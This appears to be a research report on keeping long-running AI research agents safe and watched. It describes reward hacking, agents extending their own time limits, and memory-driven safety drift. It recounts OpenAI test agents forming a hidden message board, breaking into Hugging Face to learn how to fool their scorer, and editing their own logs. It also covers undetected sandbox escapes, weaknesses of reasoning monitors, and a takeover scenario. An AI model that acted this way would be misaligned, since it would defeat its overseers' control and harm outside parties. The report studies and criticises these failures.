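The less often people check a run, the more it matters that the agent behaves as well in its last week as in its first. Even without an attacker, the agent may treat a limit as an obstacle to its goal and try to get around it, or its experience may change how it behaves, which researchers call behavioural drift.

### When a limit gets in the way

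In 2024 Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, a system that proposed machine-learning experiments, ran them and wrote papers about the results. Its developers had set a two-hour time limit, which the system changed to four hours instead of shortening its experiment. In another case it wrote a script that relaunched itself. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the developers' account in a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour.

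A time limit caps what a run can cost, and this one failed because the agent could edit the code that set it. Neither incident suggests that the agent was trying to escape control. It seems to have handled the limit like any other error in the code, and a programmer in a hurry might also have raised it.

Most recent cases involve reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Telling an agent not to cheat does not reliably stop it. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces a 2025 METR test in which a model cheated in 80% of attempts. The rate stayed at 80% when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. The differences may be noise, but none of the wordings brought the rate below 70%. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible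 Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that prohibitions during training delayed reward hacking and made it less common, but all four models still learned it.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, studied what agents do when cheating can't work. Nine models each attempted 20 repairs to large open-source programs, such as the Linux kernel, three times. Gui removed any later versions that might contain the finished repair, cut off the network and allowed the agents only to read files. The agents typically began with honest work, but when they got stuck they searched for the answer in the program's saved history, Git's raw storage and finally the rest of the disk.

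On one Linux task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere in the copied files. It looked for deleted commits, tried to reach the internet and searched the disk for a second copy of Linux. It found nothing and went back to the task.

Nearly every model did something similar, mostly on the hardest tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 was the clear exception, and Gui tested no GPT models. The results probably overstate the cheating, because some searches that Gui counts as critical, such as listing the installed libraries, can be ordinary work. Engineers are often right to check whether somebody has already fixed a bug. Such searches are more harmful in research, because an agent that finds the hidden test data can report a discovery it never made.

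Cheating also makes it hard to tell what a model can do. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on its standard setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR's estimate of the model's time horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts attempts in which the model cheated.

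It isn't clear that stronger models cheat more. Rogero cites two studies that found they generally do, though each had one developer's models as an exception. A third study found the opposite. But a long run gives any agent more chances to get stuck. In Anthropic's August trial of automated alignment research, the monitor flagged 2.4% of methods as cheating. At that rate, a run of 700 experiments would include about 17 flagged as cheating.

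### Does learning to cheat cause other bad behaviour?

An agent that games its scorer may only waste computing power, but the danger is greater if learning to cheat also changes how it behaves in other situations.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with tests they had deliberately made wrong, so that a correct solution would fail. The prompt hinted that the model could cheat by ending the program before the tests ran or by storing the expected answers in the code. By the end of training, models that learned to cheat did so almost every time.

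The researchers then put the models in unrelated situations. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop a company from adopting a system that detects misaligned AI. In another, it could frame a colleague to expand its role. Across ten measures, the cheating models behaved worse on average than models trained on a version of the problems without loopholes.

A small change to the training prompt, called inoculation prompting, prevented most of this. When Jose and Stastny told a model during training that reward hacking was acceptable in this case, it still learned to cheat, but it scored about as well on the other tests as models that had never cheated. One plausible explanation is that a model that cheats with permission is following instructions, so training doesn't teach it to break rules.

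Other results are mixed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking, and the model then showed some bad behaviour but scored 0% on their main measure of misalignment. Jose and Stastny cite another team that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, and Anthropic reports that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

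Jose and Stastny's setup probably makes the problem more likely than ordinary training would, since honest work earned nothing and the prompt described the cheats. For most current agents, the risk arises while the developer is training the model, because cheating during a later run doesn't change the weights. An agent that trains on its own experiments would be more exposed, because if it learns from whatever scores well, each successful cheat would reinforce cheating.

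### When experience makes an agent less careful

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve* to describe an agent becoming less safe as a side effect of improving itself through experience. They tested changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (how its steps fit together).

To test how changes to weights affect safety, researchers compared models before and after training on tasks that the models had generated themselves. The models became less safe, and tests every 10 steps showed a gradual decline over 200 training steps. Some of these were base models, which had little safety training to lose. A clearer example is an agent for operating computers that initially refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but did neither after training itself.

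To test memory, Shao and colleagues had a coding agent solve programming problems for three rounds and save the strategies that worked. Its weights stayed the same. To test workflow, they had a program rearrange another coding agent's steps over 20 rounds to raise that agent's score. They then asked both agents to write harmful software. The last column of the table shows the results after they added a simple instruction, such as telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision.

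| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Complied successfully | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Complied successfully | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In the remaining cases, the agent neither refused nor succeeded. The new workflow generated three answers and combined them into one. This looked harmless, but the final step could favour the most detailed answer, which might also be the most dangerous if the request was harmful.

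In another memory test, one incident was enough to change an agent's behaviour. Shao and colleagues had a simulated customer-service agent deal with users for 100 rounds and tested it with ten requests every 10 rounds. Its results were stable until round 60, when they collapsed. Since the previous test, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with good ratings. A research agent might similarly learn to favour careless shortcuts if one once produced its best score.

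The tool experiments provide less evidence about drift. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could write a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where security mattered. Eight models did something unsafe in 65.5% of cases on average, but a model can write insecure code without having drifted. In a separate test, agents rarely rejected outside programs that contained hidden malicious code, which is a serious weakness but requires an attacker to plant the code.

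### Have other researchers found the same?

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, independently found the same effect of memory. They let agents running seven models save experience from harmless web and household tasks, without changing the models' weights. Afterwards, all seven carried out more harmful requests. On one web test, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

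In one version of the experiment, agents kept adding to their memory, and GPT-4o's rate reached 51%. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the saved experience with additional instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%, almost the same as at the start, so the extra text alone was not responsible. They believe that agents learn from a memory full of completed tasks to act and never to refuse. Adding examples of refusals made the agents safer, but they then also refused some harmless requests. The lack of refusals in memory is a concern for experiment loops, because a results file lists what the agent tried and seldom what it decided not to do.

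*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated one of the original memory tests with 11 newer models. This is a less independent check because some of the researchers had worked on the first study. Ten models became less safe. GPT-5.2's unsafe responses to customer-service cases rose from 0% to 100%, although there were only about ten such cases and the researchers had designed the memories themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses with or without the memories, but it did get worse in Zhao and colleagues' tests, so its resistance seems to depend on the situation.

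Liu and colleagues also found a case where experience helped. They let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, where the agents could rewrite the file that held their own core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried to trick them with malicious instructions hidden in web pages. The attacks' success rate fell from 53% to 33% for the weakest model. For the other three models, one to three fewer attacks out of 30 succeeded.

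The forum contained an unusual amount of discussion about security, which may explain the improvement. Together, the studies suggest that the content of an agent's experience matters more than the amount, and that a record of only completed tasks tends to make the agent less cautious.

### Fifteen days in a simulated town

Most of these tests use short tasks, even when the agent has a long memory. Emergence AI built *Emergence World*, a simulated town, to study changes that appear only over days or weeks. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of the town for 15 days, each with ten agents. The agents kept diaries and memories, voted on laws and needed resources to survive. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception in every town, and only the underlying models differed.

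| Town | Survivors | Crimes | Confirmed lies about having no credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | none | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | many, throughout the run | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | about 180 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | few | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 237 | 7 |

The figure for Grok comes from Angelo (2026) in Fortune. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' claims, such as having no credits left and needing some from a neighbour, against the credit records to confirm which were lies. The Claude town had no recorded crimes but the most confirmed lies, partly because its agents survived longer. Its ten agents ran for 15 days, or 150 agent-days, and averaged about 0.12 lies per agent per day. The Grok agents ran for at most 40 agent-days, so their rate was at least 0.10.

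The study found large differences between models but little evidence that the same agents became less safe over time. In the Gemini town, agents committed crimes at a nearly constant rate throughout the run. Which other agents shared the town may have mattered more than time. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed one. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town and three in the mixed town, out of 8,168 actions, which is too few to show a change.

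These results are a poor basis for predicting a research agent's behaviour. The town gave agents special tools for punching people and burning buildings, and a laboratory agent doesn't have to beg for credits to stay alive. Akkil and colleagues used cheaper models and reported one representative run per town, although repeat runs gave similar overall outcomes. They make no claim about causes. Their way of finding the lies is still useful for testing research agents. A count of forbidden actions missed the lies, so testers should also compare the agents' reports with the logs.

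### Why a safety test goes out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a coding assistant whose weights change as people use it. Users who object to a refusal often have a good reason, so an assistant that learns from their satisfaction may gradually refuse less. It could also learn hacking techniques from legitimate security researchers, or learn to recognise safety tests and behave more cautiously during them. After enough of these changes, the original test results no longer describe the model in use.

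This argument has no experiment behind it, and it presents the problem as a future one because the weights of leading models stay fixed after release. But the agents that Shao, Zhao and their colleagues studied became less safe even though their weights didn't change. So a safety test of a new agent with an empty memory can go out of date even while weights stay fixed. For example, the customer-service agent would have passed at round 50 and failed at round 60.

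*What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 keynote, points out that many methods of making models safe assume a single model that doesn't change, so these methods may not suit one that keeps learning.

### Why bad lessons are hard to remove from weights

A person can delete a bad lesson from a note, but a lesson stored in the weights is mixed up with other skills. In the two-weight model used earlier to explain forgetting, learning task B left the weights at 0.5 and −0.5 and made the model worse at task A. Suppose A is a safety rule and B is a useful new skill. Training on A alone moves the first weight back to 1, which restores the rule. But the output for B, which should be 0, is now 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so repairing the rule has damaged the skill. Training on both tasks would solve the problem here, but in a large model nobody has a complete list of the skills to protect.

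Shao and colleagues tried to repair one of their self-trained models with extra safety training. Its rate of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

Bad lessons that agents store in documents can also be hard to remove. Liu and colleagues found that agents on Moltbook stored what they learned in several places, including logs, code and skill files. Deleting a bad note doesn't remove a tool the agent wrote because of it.

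### What could keep a learning agent safe?

One way to detect a decline in safety is to repeat the safety tests at intervals. Shao and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both detected it this way, but each test has to be large enough. If an agent has begun to carry out 5% of harmful requests, a test with ten such requests will miss the problem about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A 95% chance of catching it requires 59 requests.

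Regular testing suits gradual changes better than sudden ones. If an agent can turn unsafe at any moment and testers check it every 10 rounds, it will act unsafely for about five rounds on average before they can notice. The agent might also learn from the tests. Testers can prevent this by testing a copy and then deleting it.

Developers can also limit what an agent can do or change. Akkil and colleagues recommend software checks that block a forbidden action whatever the agent's reasoning. Gui's experiment supports this approach, because the agents could not reach the network or find the missing repairs, however hard they searched. But Rogero describes agents that looked for another route when developers blocked one, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment.

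There is less evidence for limits on learning. In the Moltbook experiment, agents that started with strict security instructions rewrote their core instructions much less often. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes keeping a model within a measurable distance of the version testers examined, and separating the parts that learn from those responsible for safe behaviour. It concedes that neither idea is fully developed. The first would need a measure of distance that reflects safety, since a small change to the weights could have a large effect on behaviour.

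Keeping restorable versions works well for memory, at least in experiments. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that removing a memory distorted by past experience substantially reduced unsafe answers. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that agents without the saved experience behaved almost as they had at the start.

Developers can also restore an earlier copy of the weights, though there seems to be no published trial of this with a learning agent in everyday use. They would need to know when the agent began learning the bad lesson, and they would lose everything it learned after that copy was saved. Restoring the weights can't take back a refund or recover a ruined sample. The agent may also learn the same bad lesson again unless people change the feedback that taught it.

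The most ambitious approach is to train a model so that its good behaviour survives later learning. Jose and Stastny tested a version of this by training a model on about 56,000 artificial documents before teaching it to cheat. The documents presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find flaws. They hoped this belief would protect the model later, as the inoculation prompt had done.

The model seemed to accept the belief and defended it in debate. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On the combined measure, where higher is worse, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 126 chance that the four worst scores all came from the runs with the documents.

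The method worked better when it taught a new connection than when it was used to replace an old one. Documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views produced cheating models with those views. Jose and Stastny also cite a study in which the benefits of early alignment training often disappeared after further training.

The Claude models' results in tests by Gui and by Liu and colleagues suggest that training can make a model more resistant to temptation and bad examples. Neither study trained those models further, so the results don't show whether the resistance would last. A developer relying on this resistance would need to retest the model after each round of learning, with the memories it has built up by then.

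## Can people keep watch over long runs?

Testers who check an agent occasionally still need to know what it does between checks. They can read its records, but a long run produces more text than anyone has time to read. A record of one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. OpenAI's agents already do about three days of work for every human workday, so people could read only a small sample of what they produce.

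If reviewers read a random share f of all sessions, and a particular act occurs in k sessions, the chance that they see it at least once is

1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share of sessions read | Act occurs in 1 session | In 10 sessions | In 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | nearly 100% |

Sampling sessions works well for catching repeated behaviour. If an agent looks for hidden test data in 100 sessions, reviewers who read 1% of all sessions have a 63% chance of noticing. Sampling works badly for a single serious act, such as a break-in, because reviewers would have to read 95% of sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it. These figures assume that reviewers always recognise the behaviour. If they recognise it only half the time, the 63% falls to 39%. Reviewers also usually read a session after it has ended, when they can no longer stop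 anything.

### What false alarms cost

An automated monitor can read every session as it runs. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical arrangement, in which one leading AI model reviews another's actions and written reasoning, alongside ordinary security software. The monitor can block an action or alert a person.

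But a monitor that raises too many false alarms uses up the time it was supposed to save. Suppose agents complete 10,000 sessions a day, ten of which contain something serious, and a person needs half an hour to check each alarm. The table compares two possible settings for the monitor.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Serious sessions caught | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
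| False alarms a day | 100 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 8% | 41% |
| Time spent checking each day | 55 hours | 8.5 hours |

The sensitive setting would keep about seven people busy full time. They would see 11 false alarms for every real one and might start to dismiss every alarm. The strict setting needs about one person but misses three serious sessions a day instead of one. AISI made a similar trade-off with a monitor that looks for cheating in its tests. It adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because some cases may still be missed.

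A monitor that judges each action separately is more likely to raise a false alarm in a long run, because it has more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, it will flag 63% of harmless runs that contain 1,000 actions. A monitor can instead judge the whole sequence, which also helps it catch harmful runs in which every step looks harmless on its own. OpenAI had added this kind of monitoring for long tasks by July 2026. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Stephen Casper of Harvard University, who thought it should already have been standard.

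### A message board nobody planned

Casper was reacting to the most serious known failure to keep watch over AI agents. That month, agents in one of OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data as proof of success. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The company intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

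Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The agents rarely gave up, and those that reasoned for longer were more likely to go out of bounds.

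*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents that got stuck found they could leave messages for one another through a service they all used. More than 50 agents joined this improvised message board within a few hours, and about 1,200 used it between 8 and 13 July, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. One agent acted as coordinator and assigned work to others, who often passed parts of it on.

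The board gave the agents a shared external memory. An agent's discoveries stayed there after its run ended, and agents that started days later could build on them. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability could not have achieved some of the results alone. Some agents also altered records of their own actions.

By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were attacking Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers, obtained passwords and similar credentials, and copied four private collections of code.

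Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the answer to any task without solving it. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores.

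### Eight weeks of warnings

The dates below come from OpenAI's blog post and from its technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | In a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents getting online without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop |
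| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the shared service. OpenAI later rebuilds it, which clears the messages |
| 7–8 July | The tests resume. Agents set up a new board and get online again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces an attack. OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the attack |
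| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

It therefore took OpenAI nine days from the start of the break-in, and a week from its end, to learn what its agents had done. By then, about eight weeks had passed since its staff first saw an agent using a message board.

The alert on 27 June was correct, and the people who investigated it identified the message board. A better monitor would not have prevented the failure that followed, because the team that had noticed the problem in May, the staff on call in June and the leaders who handled the crash in July each knew only part of what had happened. OpenAI says the leaders did not know about the board or understand its importance.

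Clearing the messages also removed only part of what the agents had learned, because the habit of looking for other agents was probably in the research model's weights. The model had trained during the weeks when the first board existed, and OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model.

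OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' chains of thought during many training runs and most of its internal coding, but not during these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, and they might do less well on something unfamiliar.

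Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour is much shorter than nine days, but agents can still do a lot in that time. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At that rate, agents would take about 290 more actions before staff had to pause the work. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut down a run automatically, which would remove the delay, but every false alarm would then interrupt legitimate work.

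### How much could outsiders find out?

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. The company gave them the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 full records of agents' actions and reasoning. It twice invited them back to look at more data. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

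OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of the company's safeguards. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model that led the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. METR had earlier proposed that outside investigators be able to run every model involved and search its training data, and acknowledged that a full investigation might take months. The six-day investigation could cover only a small part of that work.

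They also had too much to read. Reading 1,300 records of one million tokens each would take one person about 32 working years, and many of the records were several times that length. So they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, which could make its reasons look better than they were. The investigators saw no sign that the agents doing the analysis lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

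The main counts are more reliable than the account of the agents' motives. To check the counts, the investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that their records included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that too little activity was missing to change the overall picture. The account of motives depends much more on what the AI analysts highlighted and how they summarised it.

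### Cheating on a test or a warning?

Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, does not think the agents had "gone rogue". OpenAI had given them a task, and they completed it by cheating. OpenAI likewise said its models were trying to solve the test and had no malicious intent. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

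On this view, the attack was an extreme case of reward hacking with fairly ordinary causes. OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks, did not isolate them properly and ran them without its usual safeguards. There is good evidence that these conditions mattered. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold.

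Cotra sees the incident as a serious warning about loss of control. Six months earlier, the typical reward hack was a single agent editing a test or finding an answer file. In this incident, more than a thousand agents worked together for days on general ways to defeat the scoring process. She feels this is more than halfway from those earlier hacks to a full AI takeover.

Cotra thinks a group of agents could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and weaken the systems meant to detect it. The company would keep supplying computing power and building better models, which the group could recruit. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could end up controlling the company. Her argument does not require the agents to hate people. In August, she expected that leading agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. She considers the later steps plausible,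 but the incident provides little direct evidence for them.

The July agents seem to have lacked the goal of continuing to operate secretly, which this scenario requires. They put great effort into fooling an automated scorer and much less into hiding from people. Cotra worries that they could easily have done the reverse.

But Woodward's explanation doesn't fit everything the agents did. Some stopped working on their own tasks and looked for access or information that might help the group. Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own results. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for this, so at least some agents had replaced their assigned goal with one they picked up from other agents. OpenAI suspects this began with training in which agents learned to cooperate on shared tasks.

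Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, takes a position in between. He thinks "rogue" is a fair word for behaviour so far outside what OpenAI intended, even if the model had no malicious goals. That seems right. It also means that people who run such tests can't rely on a model's good motives for protection, since Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in either way.

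The two views differ more on what to do next. If impossible tasks and poor isolation were the main causes, better-designed tests should prevent most such incidents. Cotra calls relying on this alone a "losing battle", because in six months, agents that are still inclined to cheat will be better at finding gaps. She wants training that removes this inclination.

There is early evidence that training can help. OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already understood. Other developers have had similar problems. METR had documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions by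 May 2026. After the July attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Can monitors rely on written reasoning?

The July agents would have been fairly easy to catch, because they wrote down what they were doing. Several noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and then continued. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had recommended that developers invest in reading such reasoning. It called the method promising but imperfect, and warned that it could be fragile.

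Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only while the model needs to write down its important thoughts and does so openly. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in *Loss of Oversight* that the foundations of AI oversight would probably erode unless people acted to protect them. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that monitors depend on were weakening, some faster than expected.

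A monitor can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write down. According to the Chinese news site iFeng, GPT-6 Astra wrote no working in AISI's tests and solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes.

Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their reasoning when told to, though this is still hard for them to keep up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this ability only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use.

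In a third test, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

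OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, looks for the causes by studying how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what their reasoning shows. Models get better at reasoning without writing with some changes to their architecture and as their perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, much like the score in autoresearch. Models' control over what their reasoning shows can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models. Wang and colleagues call these abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

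If an automated AI research agent lowers a large model's prediction error, it improves the model in the ordinary way but probably also makes it harder to monitor. Prediction error doesn't measure that second effect, so developers would have to measure it separately.

Written reasoning may stay useful longest for monitoring long runs. Days of coordinated work involve far more to keep track of than a problem that takes a student 40 minutes, so a model will probably still need to write a lot down. Developers can also avoid training models to hide their reasoning. A model that is punished for writing down a bad plan may learn to carry out the plan without writing it down. OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, which might be why the July agents were so open in theirs.

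Mills (2026) points out in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. Astra, for example, got a perfect result on OpenAI's new test and the best result on AISI's test of unwritten reasoning. If a model behaves better, people need to catch it less often. But they have to rely on tests to learn whether it does, and AISI found that models sometimes act differently when someone is monitoring them. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control is already falling behind what the models can do.

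### Reading activity inside the model

A monitor could also look at the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes to produce each word. These exist whether or not the model writes anything down.

The simplest tool is a linear probe. Developers record the internal activity as a list of numbers, h₁ to hₙ, while the model gives honest answers and deceptive ones. They then choose coefficients c₁ to cₙ so that

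score = c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … + cₙhₙ

is high for the deceptive answers and low for the honest ones. During a run, a score above some threshold raises an alarm.

A probe takes little enough computation to run on every step, but it detects only the kind of behaviour in its training examples. Developers must still trade missed cases against false alarms when they set its threshold. If continual learning changes an agent's weights, the same numbers inside the model may no longer indicate the same behaviour, so developers would need to test the probe again after each update.

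More ambitious tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic's team is moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Translation into text is going better, and Anthropic already monitors its products with tools based on it. Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. AISI similarly concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace written reasoning.

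A translation can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice, because people have no other readable version to compare it with. It is probably most useful as a second opinion. If the translated activity includes a plan that is missing from the written reasoning, a person should look at the run, even though the translation may turn out to be wrong.

### Why agents in a team check less

Many long runs now involve teams of agents, and it would help if the agents monitored one another. But Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that teams can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others could act instead. Agents in teams checked for problems less often, and when they found one, they more often ignored it or passed it on.

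More agents can therefore mean less checking overall. Suppose that an agent working alone checks a risky step 80% of the time, while each agent in a team of five checks it only 20% of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them checks is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The team does worse than the single agent, even though it has five chances to catch the problem. Agents that run the same model may also skip the same checks, which would lower the figure further.

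Agents on the July message board showed a related weakness by trusting one another too easily. OpenAI describes one that stopped because it doubted it had permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A few agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part, but hundreds of others carried on.

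Srinivasan and colleagues found that letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help. Making one agent responsible for safety did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team. Both make it clearer who should check what. But having a coordinator is not enough by itself, since the July agents had one and it spent most of its time assigning them ways to cheat.

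## Which rules and pauses limit these systems?

Most rules on AI apply when a company releases a model, but long research runs often use unreleased models. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A rule that takes effect on release would not apply to such a model, however much research it did.

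Tests before release can also miss problems that appear only in long use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after staff using it found failures that existing tests had not caught.

### Company thresholds for automated research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each written a framework that names a level of automated AI research at which they would take extra precautions. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (revised July 2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (revised April 2026).

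| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | High: the model helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Models could replace all research staff at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | AI use substantially speeds up AI progress, or models could replace any team of AI researchers at similar cost |
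| Measurement | Capability tests and expert judgement | Tests, staff views and the estimated pace of progress | Early-warning tests and evidence of Google's own progress |
| Response | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and a published risk report | Stronger security, and a written safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
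| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal "governance function" |

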